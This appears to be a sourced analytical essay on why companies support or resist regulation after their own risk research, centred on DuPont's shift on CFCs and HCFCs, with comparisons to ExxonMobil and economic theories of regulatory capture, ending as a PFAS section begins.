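# When a company's own risk research leads it to support regulation

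## How companies respond to their own risk research

Companies have responded in opposite ways when their own scientists found that a product was dangerous, so the knowledge alone cannot explain what they did. In 1986 scientists at DuPont, then the dominant producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, insulating foam and aerosol sprays), concluded that rising production would damage the ozone layer. The company supported international limits that year and a full phase-out in 1988, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air*. Exxon's scientists had been warning their executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that the company's forecasts were about as good as those of academic and government researchers, but that in public it exaggerated the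 uncertainties and disparaged climate models.

Internal risk research means studies of a product's dangers that the company selling it carries out or pays for. This includes university research that a company funds. In the 1970s, for example, DuPont and other chemical companies spent $3–5 million on academic research into whether CFCs harmed ozone. The subject is newly relevant because of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They test their own models for dangerous behavior and lobby over the laws that would govern those models.

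### The range of responses

A company that finds a danger in its own product has roughly six courses open to it.

- It can publish the finding and back a binding rule, meaning that it supports a specific law or treaty restricting its own product, both in public and in its lobbying.
- It can publish the finding and resist the rule, usually on the ground that the evidence is too thin or the cost too high.
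- It can make a voluntary commitment to change or withdraw the product, which no regulator enforces.
- It can stay silent and keep the finding in house.
- It can stop the research, so that there is nothing further to disclose.
- It can run a doubt campaign, an organized public effort to make the evidence of harm look weaker or less settled than the company knows it to be.

Companies combine these responses and switch between them. While DuPont was funding ozone research in the 1970s, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

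Honest resistance and a doubt campaign can be hard to tell apart, because any young science has real uncertainties. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, used dates to separate them. They coded 187 documents, and treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable through 1990 and doubt that humans were the cause as reasonable through 1995, the years when the UN's climate science panel first reached each conclusion. Among documents that took a position, 83% of peer-reviewed papers and 80% of internal documents accepted that climate change is real and human-caused, compared with 12% of the company's paid opinion-style advertisements in *The New York Times*, 81% of which expressed doubt. The study treats Exxon, Mobil and the merged ExxonMobil as a single company, but the advertisements came from Mobil and later from ExxonMobil,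 so part of the gap may reflect differences between two firms that were separate until 1999.

ExxonMobil replied that it had suppressed nothing, and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. Those articles are a fair answer to a charge of hiding research, but they don't address Supran and Oreskes's charge, which was about what the company told the general public. Supran and Oreskes also found that none of the advertisements discuss the risk of "stranded assets", fossil fuel holdings that lose their value as the world cuts emissions, although 24 of the documents do.

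Publishing risk findings and backing regulation are separate choices. A company can let its scientists publish freely while its lobbyists oppose every bill on the subject, or support a rule while keeping its own studies private. It can also welcome "sensible regulation" in general without backing any specific rule. In 1976 DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, had a senior executive work with Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required companies to test new chemicals at their own expense. Maxwell and Briscoe note that DuPont was resisting specific rules on its own products at the same time.

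### Three explanations for backing a rule

Participants in the CFC negotiations disagreed about why they succeeded. The companies said that they had simply followed the science, and diplomats credited a new environmental consciousness. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's commercial interests and on the prospect of strict domestic regulation in the United States. The same disagreement comes up whenever a company asks for a rule on itself, and there are three main explanations to choose from:

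- The evidence persuaded the company, which would have backed the rule even at a loss.
- The rule pays, because it creates a market for the company's other products or burdens its competitors.
- A harsher rule was coming, and the company preferred the milder one.

The threat of a harsher rule changes what a company compares a proposal with. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year with no rule, $80 million under a mild rule and $40 million under a strict one. Without the threat of the strict rule, the company should oppose the mild one. If it believes that supporting the mild rule would prevent the strict one, it should support it once the chance of the strict rule passes one in three, even if nothing about the product or the science has changed.

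### Why an industry might want regulation

The idea that regulation can benefit the companies it governs has a long history in economics. George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help with fixing prices. Because cash subsidies attract new firms that then share the money, Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry.

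One of the article's tests uses the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect of a rule meant to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana limited cargo to 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railroad station, and to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

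Economists use the term regulatory capture for the general problem of a regulated industry shaping the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. The term is often associated with Stigler's article, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it there. The explanation for capture draws on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. An essay in ProMarket (2021) explains that a compact group of producers can organize, lobby and pay for campaigns more easily than a large, scattered and poorly informed body of consumers.

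Stigler's claim is too strong. Another essay in ProMarket, for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but treated them as rare. The economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a less absolute version, which the blog Conversable Economist describes in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman points out that a rule can improve health or safety and still favor large firms. Drug companies in the United States must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and big companies can bear that cost far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to exit. So a company's gain from a rule is not evidence that the rule fails to protect the public. Regulation also doesn't always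 favor the largest firms. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler examined, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how self-interest and principle can combine to support regulation. Yandle joined a White House agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. But industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of them. Yandle explains this using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, and regulators are content because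 it is easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". It is crude in at least one way that bears on risk research, because it assigns the two roles to different people. A company that publishes evidence of harm and then asks for a rule plays both. Yandle has since applied the phrase to artificial intelligence, in an essay that Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page lists as "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism".

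*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company gains from a burden that falls on its whole industry. The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Higher costs make the competitors produce less, which lets the dominant firm charge more or sell more. The competitors need not go out of business, and, unlike in a price war, the dominant firm need not sacrifice profits first. One example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

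The strategy can pay even when the dominant firm's own costs go up. The condition is that the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost, which works out as:

r / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × e)) > c

Here r is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), c is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and m is the dominant firm's market share. The price elasticities of market demand and of the rivals' supply, d and e, measure how strongly buyers and rivals respond to a change in price. Suppose a rule adds $10 a unit to the rivals' costs, the dominant firm has half the market, d is 0.5 and e is 1. The price then rises by $5, and the dominant firm gains from the rule as long as its own average cost rises by less than that. The less sensitive buyers are to price, the larger the cost increase the firm can accept and still gain. The model leaves out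 any harm from the product itself, so it can show that a safety rule would be profitable for someone, but not whether the safety is worth the price.

There is decent evidence that companies are more likely to support regulation when it would be expensive for their competitors. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) studied lobbying on a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, and found that firms were significantly more likely to lobby for it when their competitors faced high costs. The aluminum producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which bought power from a utility that ran almost entirely on coal, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

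### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different expectations about when a company changes its position, what its internal documents contain, and which version of the rule it asks for.

| Evidence | The research persuaded it | The rule pays | A harsher rule was coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after new findings, whatever the politics | After it has a substitute, or learns that rivals face higher costs | As a strict rule becomes likely |
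| Internal documents | Managers act on the scientists' conclusions and accept a loss | Forecasts of prices, margins and market share | Assessments of bills, regulators and elections |
| Preferred version | Strict enough to remove the danger | Hard on competitors, easy on its own products | The mildest that will head off the strict one |

Timing is the easiest of these to observe. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the requirement burdened its biggest competitors, which ran older natural gas plants, far more, and by 2007 it had joined a campaign for a stricter one. Kennard attributes the change to relative costs and gives new climate research no role in it.

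Most cases are less clear, because alarming research also alarms politicians. A company that changes its position a year after a major finding may be responding to the finding or to the bills that followed it. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) discusses a related pattern in the history of the welfare state, where businesses often endorsed reforms just before they passed. Such late support may mean only that the businesses expected to lose, in which case historians who take it at face value will misread what they wanted. One way to check is to see whether a company still supports regulation when legislation is no longer likely.

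Internal documents are better evidence of motive than speeches or testimony, but they usually become public through lawsuits, leaks or the company's own selection, so those available may not be representative. The version of the rule a company prefers is probably more informative still, because a company that says it wants regulation has to take positions on dates, exemptions and penalties, and those positions cost money. Even then, if a strict rule would also help sell the company's new product, its support could come from conviction, profit or both.

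Political scientists have mostly explained companies' positions on regulation by expected profit and the threat of regulation. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, sorts companies by whether they expect to gain or lose from a rule and by how much regulatory pressure they perceive. Companies that expect to lose oppose a rule when pressure is low and hedge when it is high by supporting a milder one. Those that expect to gain support a rule when pressure is high and may stay uninvolved otherwise. *Breaking Ranks* (2025), a study of business coalitions, adds pressure from other companies, which can lead a firm to oppose environmental rules for the sake of its allies. Neither account treats a company's own research as a separate factor. That may be a gap in the theories, or research may rarely change a company's position unless other factors favor the same change.

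New leadership might also explain a reversal, but Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules it out for DuPont, arguing that management was consistent across the period. More than one explanation can be true. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the CFC treaty. If so, the question is which of them a company could have lacked and still supported regulation.

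### Four conditions

Four conditions might separate the companies that back a rule from those that fight it. There are signs of all four in the records of chemical, oil, tobacco, social media and AI companies.

- Substitutes: whether the company has, or could soon have, a product to sell in place of the one that the rule would restrict.
- Position against competitors: whether the rule would burden rivals more than the company itself.
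- Liability exposure: what the company stands to lose in lawsuits over harm, including over what it knew and when.
- The threat of a harsher rule: whether the company expects stricter regulation if it does nothing.

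## DuPont and CFCs

DuPont was studying how CFCs affected the environment before anyone had linked them to the ozone layer. In 1972 it invited the world's other CFC manufacturers to a meeting, noting that users released nearly a billion pounds of these gases a year and that it would be "prudent" to investigate their effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research panel. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, say the panel eventually spent $20 million or more on university and government research.

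### The 1974 warning and DuPont's pledge

The warning about CFCs came from outside the industry. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland told reporters that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in hairsprays, deodorants and similar aerosols.

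DuPont's vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that year that the theory was "purely speculative", according to the advocacy magazine Multinational Monitor (1990). In a *New York Times* advertisement in June 1975, the company promised to stop production if there was "reputable evidence" of a health hazard. It also warned that CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year and more than 200,000 jobs to the American economy.

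Others in the industry behaved worse than DuPont. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents, and Andersen and colleagues describe efforts to blacklist scientists who spoke out on policy. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile history of the company, quotes DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish" two weeks after the advertisement. If the quotation is accurate, he was much more certain than the evidence allowed. But most of DuPont's campaign looks more like resistance than a doubt campaign, because it mainly argued that nobody had yet shown the theory to be correct, which was true at the time.

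The pledge was weak in a different way because DuPont never specified what evidence would count as reputable, how large a hazard would justify stopping production, or who would decide. Around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, and the EPA proposed extending its restrictions beyond aerosols and in time banning CFCs. DuPont responded by helping to organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to fight the proposal, rather than by preparing to stop production.

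### Losing the aerosol market

DuPont lost the argument over aerosols mainly to consumers. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies banned nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, after most American manufacturers had switched.

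American producers were left with too many factories for the remaining demand, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. Most European governments rejected a ban on CFCs in spray cans, so Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling them for that use. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost 20% of the global market because the United States acted alone. DuPont believed that activists had frightened the public into supporting a policy that the science did not justify.

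The scientific case for regulating CFCs then weakened. Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new restrictions. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the rest cost too much to compete with CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

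Stopping work on substitutes for CFCs was a reasonable business decision, but it made DuPont's 1975 pledge harder to keep. The company had promised to give up CFCs if the evidence showed they were harmful, and it would then need something else to sell.

### The 1986 assessment

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this loss, which the press soon called the ozone hole; the models had projected a slow decline over many decades. Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. The cause mattered less politically, and by the spring of 1986 environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts.

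That June, two DuPont scientists began a systematic review of the evidence. Joe Steed was a chemical physicist and the environmental manager of the Freon division, which made the company's CFCs. Mac McFarland was an atmospheric scientist whom DuPont had hired in the early 1980s. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report to calculate how ozone would change under various scenarios for future CFC production.

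DuPont had argued for years that regulators could wait because total CFC production was not rising. Figures that manufacturers reported through their trade association now showed that it was, because sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. Forecasters expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely. Steed and McFarland found that such growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested.

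In its September 1986 position statement, DuPont wrote that models predicted no significant change in total ozone for at least several decades at the emission levels of the time, but significant loss if emissions reached three to five times those levels. If production grows 3% a year, it triples in about 37 years and reaches five times its starting level in about 54. Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) cites projections in which the harm to public health was 90% greater with emissions growing at 2.5% a year than at 1.2%.

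Steed and McFarland concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Their models and assumptions resembled published ones, so outside scientists could probably have worked out most of what DuPont learned from the assessment. The assessment mattered because the company's own experts had reached the conclusion, using production figures that the industry had compiled.

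The science and the politics behind this decision are hard to separate, partly because Steed worked on both. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont worked to persuade the Alliance's members to support international limits, then waited for the Alliance to announce its support before announcing its own.

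In the September statement, signed by Freon division director Joseph Glas, DuPont said it still saw no immediate hazard. But it now expected the scientific uncertainties to take decades to resolve, and since nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, it concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" in the meantime. DuPont endorsed a protocol to the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty that had committed governments to cooperate on ozone research without limiting any chemical. It also said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

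The five-year estimate weakened the industry's case for delay. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty while maintaining that the science justified a cap, not a reduction. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute its support for a rule stricter than its own research justified to its fear of even stricter US regulation.

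### What the substitutes were worth

DuPont had less to lose from a phase-out than its market share suggests. In the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. But CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its revenue in 1987. Margins were also poor. Large customers received substantial discounts, and after-tax operating income from CFCs was about 1.6% of sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s.

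The substitutes seemed likely to be a better business than CFCs. DuPont expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs, while a team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 thought they would cost only 3 to 5 times as much to produce. Few companies could do the difficult chemical engineering required and build the plants, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Buyers could afford the substitutes because the CFCs in a refrigerator or an air conditioner were a small part of its price. A company that sold 40% of its former volume at five times the price would double its revenue, though its profit would depend on how much more the new chemicals cost to make.

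Substitutes could not sell while CFCs remained freely available, since no customer would pay five times as much for a chemical that did the same job. Even a freeze on production would change that, because customers in growing markets would not stay with a product whose supply might run short. DuPont and the other producers therefore saw a cap as the first step toward replacing CFCs altogether.

DuPont's spending on substitutes rose and fell with the prospects for regulation. The amounts below come from Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Another estimate for the 1970s is much lower, at $3–4 million a year.

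| Period | Regulation of CFCs | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | American aerosol ban; wider limits under discussion | About $70 million in total |
| Early 1980s | EPA proposal stalls | Little or none |
| 1986 | Treaty negotiations ahead; EPA calling for deep cuts | Program revived |
| 1988 | Montreal Protocol signed the year before | More than $30 million |
| 1989 | Governments preparing a full phase-out | More than $45 million |

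DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, so the popular claim that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were about to expire is wrong. The lack of patent protection helps explain why CFCs earned so little, but it cannot explain a change of position in 1986, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that it had played no part.

### Why DuPont wanted a worldwide rule

In its statement, DuPont argued that only cooperation among countries would work because ozone loss is a global problem. The argument is correct as far as it goes, since a ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it enters the atmosphere, and a limit in one country achieves little if production grows elsewhere.

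The company also had the aerosol ban in mind. A second American rule would again have restricted DuPont in its largest market without restricting ICI or Atochem. In 1987 DuPont still told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Its support for the Montreal Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

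European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty that would create a market for it. Their suspicion was sensible, since a producer with a secret substitute would have behaved much as DuPont did. They reluctantly accepted the case for a global limit, but only one that allowed some growth.

Patent evidence suggests that DuPont had not made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes before the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the common belief that substitutes were ready before the treaty. The study compares molecules that could replace CFCs with others that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone depletion. In the paper's 2021 version, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group after the Protocol, and scientific articles by 500%. Patents would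 not reveal a process that DuPont was keeping secret, but the company's heavy spending in 1988 and 1989 also suggests that most of the work had yet to be done.

In 1986, DuPont did not yet have a full substitute but was confident that it could make one. It had published a list of promising compounds in 1980 and had good reason to think that it could develop them faster than smaller rivals. One of them, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but refrigerators and air conditioners would need redesigning to use it more widely.

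### March 1988

The argument about the pledge continued after the Montreal Protocol. On February 22, 1988, three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, wrote to DuPont asking it to honor its 1970s pledge. Heckert, by then the chairman, replied on March 4. He repeated the pledge but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* (1988).

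On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists assembled by NASA, published its review of the measurements. Aircraft flights over Antarctica the previous year had already linked chlorine to the ozone hole. The panel found that ozone had fallen by 1.7–3% over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. The models had projected such losses only for the future, and nobody could explain why they had come so soon.

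McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He presumably knew its findings before March 15, which makes Heckert's letter look odd, but Maxwell and Briscoe say he advised management only once the report was public. He and Steed then told the director of the Freon division that restoring the stratosphere would require eliminating almost all CFC production. Senior management agreed within days.

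On March 24, 20 days after refusing the senators, Heckert wrote to them again. He said DuPont would aim for "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs, but gave no date. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) reported that the company's own analysis now showed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal limits, even if they took full effect in five years instead of ten. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, told the paper that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all".

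### Was it the science?

DuPont said yes, and Dwight Bedsole, a company spokesman, testified that "not one time that week did anyone discuss" the financial effect of the decision. Glas told *The New York Times* that the news had delighted his children and that "it felt good". Abbotts (1990) repeats this story in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, with some skepticism about the rest of the industry.

Bedsole's testimony may be accurate, but it covers only one week. DuPont had worked out the commercial consequences two years earlier, and by 1988 it already expected its future business to be in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore treat the March decision as an acceleration of the one made in 1986. ICI's spokesman similarly said at the time that it had long been clear that these chemicals would eventually disappear. DuPont also had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to chemistry. Its managers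 knew that the panel's findings would speed up regulation, and its vice president for external affairs warned that a competitor might announce a phase-out first and take the credit.

Haas makes the best case for the influence of science. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, which he calls an epistemic community, changed policy by persuading individuals and gaining a place in official decisions. By influencing the United States government and DuPont, the network changed the situation facing every other government and producer. McFarland's role fits this account well. He worked alongside the scientists who established the ozone losses and took their conclusions directly to the managers who could act on them. Without someone like him, a company might have taken months to reach the same view or commissioned its own review.

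Falkner objects that the panel's report did not prove that CFCs caused the losses or prescribe any policy. Most industries that used CFCs had access to the same findings and kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, and DuPont could have done the same. In Falkner's view, DuPont saw where the science was heading and expected to have more say over a phase-out if it endorsed one early.

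DuPont organized the opposition when the EPA proposed a ban in 1980, even though the official forecast of ozone loss was then 16%, far worse than the estimates that followed, and the company had just published its list of possible substitutes. Research and a possible substitute were evidently not enough to make it support regulation. At the time, a new administration could be expected to drop the proposal, and any rule would have applied only in the United States. By 1986, the ozone hole had made American regulation much harder to stop, and the Vienna Convention had created a way to bind European competitors as well.

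DuPont's changing claims about substitutes also count against a purely scientific explanation. Before 1986, it argued that CFCs had no effective replacements in refrigeration and electronics. When it supported a treaty, it said replacements could be ready in about five years. In the 1990s, when customers still wanted CFCs, it said it was still producing them because replacements were not available for every use. Each claim is defensible, since developing a chemical takes time and depends on demand, but the company's emphasis changed whenever its position did.

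The science probably determined when DuPont acted, and the economics probably made it willing to. If CFCs had made up 30% of its revenue and it had nothing similar to sell instead, McFarland's advice would probably not have persuaded the board within days. The German company Hoechst offers some support for this, since it was the first chemical company to stop making CFCs, in 1994, and they accounted for about 0.5% of its turnover. DuPont also did not habitually act on its own findings. In the same years, it was far less open about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

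Lawsuits play almost no part in these accounts. Nobody could trace a particular skin cancer to DuPont's CFCs rather than a competitor's, so DuPont risked less liability by admitting the danger than it would have with a product that harmed identifiable customers.

### What the customers did

DuPont's plan depended on its customers buying the new chemicals, and many of them didn't. Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. This was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and the chemical industry had warned that CFC-113 would be especially difficult to replace. In 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced a cleaning agent derived from natural products. Other companies redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

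European aerosol makers moved to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's proposed replacement. In Germany, Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and within a few years such models had 90% of the household market. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals eventually switched to fluorine-based substitutes. Better containment, other technologies and doing without the chemicals accounted for the rest.

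Falkner regards the Montreal Protocol as a second-best outcome for the producers, who had fought regulation for more than ten years and then paid heavily to adapt. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large producers as joint winners at the expense of small ones that could not make the new chemicals. The accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates what DuPont expected in 1986 from what it got. It expected to sell less at much higher prices, and the expected profit is what matters for judging its motives. But the market shrank faster than DuPont had planned, and Congress added a windfall profits tax on CFCs in 1990.

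Refrigeration and air conditioning companies were slower to stop using CFCs, and DuPont ended up pressing these customers to hurry. In 1991 it brought forward its target for ending CFC production to 1996, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. It later planned to stop American production in 1994. Carmakers objected that 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for their air conditioners. The government asked DuPont to continue production for another year, and it did.

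### Resisting limits on HCFCs

The substitutes DuPont could sell soonest were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), including HCFC-22, which was once called CFC-22. HCFCs still contain chlorine, but most of it never reaches the stratosphere because the molecules break down lower in the atmosphere. The 1987 treaty did not restrict them. By 1988, scientists were warning that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable as well, but DuPont and others expanded production.

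When environmental groups proposed to ban many HCFCs, DuPont returned to arguments it had once made for CFCs. In January 1990, Bedsole told a House subcommittee to "be sceptical about claims" that other technologies could serve instead in the near term. The company argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in the substitutes. It hoped to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs.

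DuPont had a serious argument that without a reliable supply of HCFCs, refrigerator makers might keep using CFCs for longer, and more chlorine would reach the stratosphere. Congress was not persuaded, and its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act included an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont had accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs, but it defended others such as HCFC-123, which depletes less than 2% as much ozone as the common refrigerant CFC-12.

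DuPont did better in the international negotiations. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 but set only a voluntary deadline of 2040 for HCFCs. In Copenhagen two years later, the American delegation secured permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030, a result Falkner credits to lobbying by DuPont and France's Elf Atochem. In Vienna in 1995, governments set 2020 as the end date for HCFCs but allowed another ten years of supply for existing equipment.

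The contrast between DuPont's and ICI's positions on CFCs and HCFCs is the clearest evidence in this case that a company's products shape its response to research. In 1991 DuPont executives took new findings on Arctic ozone to the head of the EPA and urged faster action on CFCs. In the same period the company was resisting early limits on HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer through the same chemistry but much more weakly. ICI had been slow to accept limits on CFCs, but it had put more of its money into chlorine-free substitutes and told the British government that an early move to them was feasible. European governments other than France came to advocate strict limits on HCFCs, and the United States became the main obstacle.

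### From HFCs to HFOs

The chlorine-free substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. They do almost no damage to ozone, and one of them, HFC-134a, became the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and the industry knew this when it introduced them. As their use grew, they needed substitutes too.

McFarland also belonged to a small team of scientists, led by Guus Velders, whose 2007 paper showed how much the Montreal Protocol had done to slow global warming. The team's 2009 paper on the climate benefits of restricting HFCs helped motivate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which the treaty's members agreed to phase down HFCs. In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires a similar reduction in supply.

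In 2015, DuPont spun off Chemours, which took over its refrigerants business. Chemours sells hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer refrigerants that break down quickly and cause far less warming. Unlike the old CFCs, they have patent protection. In its *Petition for Reconsideration* (2023), Chemours told the EPA that it had supported both the AIM Act and ratification of the Kigali Amendment.

In its petition, Chemours asked for a stricter rule. The EPA had just restricted the use of HFCs in new equipment according to their global warming potential, which measures how much a ton of gas warms the climate compared with a ton of carbon dioxide. The limit for home and light commercial air conditioning was 700. But the agency had exempted major components, and Chemours objected that owners could rebuild old systems "from the inside out" and keep using high-warming HFCs indefinitely. It also objected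 that American manufacturers of these components had to use HFCs that counted against the national limit, while importers of components already filled with refrigerant did not. Chemours also challenged the rule in court, and an EPA list of petitions shows that case as suspended.

Closing the loophole would have been sound environmental policy, and it would also have increased demand for what Chemours sells. Like DuPont in 1986, Chemours supported regulation that would give customers more reason to buy a new product, but unlike DuPont, it already had the product.

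The EPA (2024) agreed to reconsider the exemption, but after a change of administration it proposed looser limits in September 2025 and adopted them in May 2026 (EPA, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026). New supermarket refrigeration systems may now use refrigerants with a warming potential of up to 1,400 until 2032. The earlier rule would have set the limit at 150 or 300 from 2027. Contractors may install air conditioners made or imported before 2025 until the stock runs out. The agency expects the changes to save $976 million by 2050. The AIM Act's cuts in the total supply of HFCs remain in force.

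That combination has turned part of the industry against the relaxation. In June 2026 three trade associations representing distributors and contractors challenged parts of the new rule in court. According to PHCC (2026), the plumbing and heating contractors' association, they argue that the rule threatens to destabilize the refrigerant market by raising demand for HFCs in supermarkets and cold storage while the law is reducing the supply. The environmentalists also went to court the following month, with NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026).

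## DuPont, 3M and the PFAS chemicals

While DuPont was moving toward limits on CFCs, it was withholding what it knew about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, from regulators and people living near its West Virginia plant. In 1988, the year it promised to stop making CFCs, it learned that PFOA causes cancer in animals. In 1991, while urging the EPA to act faster on CFCs, it refused its scientists money for a further study of PFOA. The same company, under overlapping leadership, responded in both ways, so its general character explains neither response well.

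### PFOA and PFOS

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, which DuPont called C8) and PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonic acid) belong to a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals called PFAS. Strong carbon-fluorine bonds make these chemicals repel oil and water and withstand heat. The chemicals also barely break down in the environment or the human body, so journalists call them "forever chemicals".

DuPont used PFOA, which it bought from 3M between 1951 and 2001, to stabilize the reaction that produces Teflon. 3M used PFOS and related compounds in Scotchgard fabric treatments, grease-resistant food packaging and firefighting foam.

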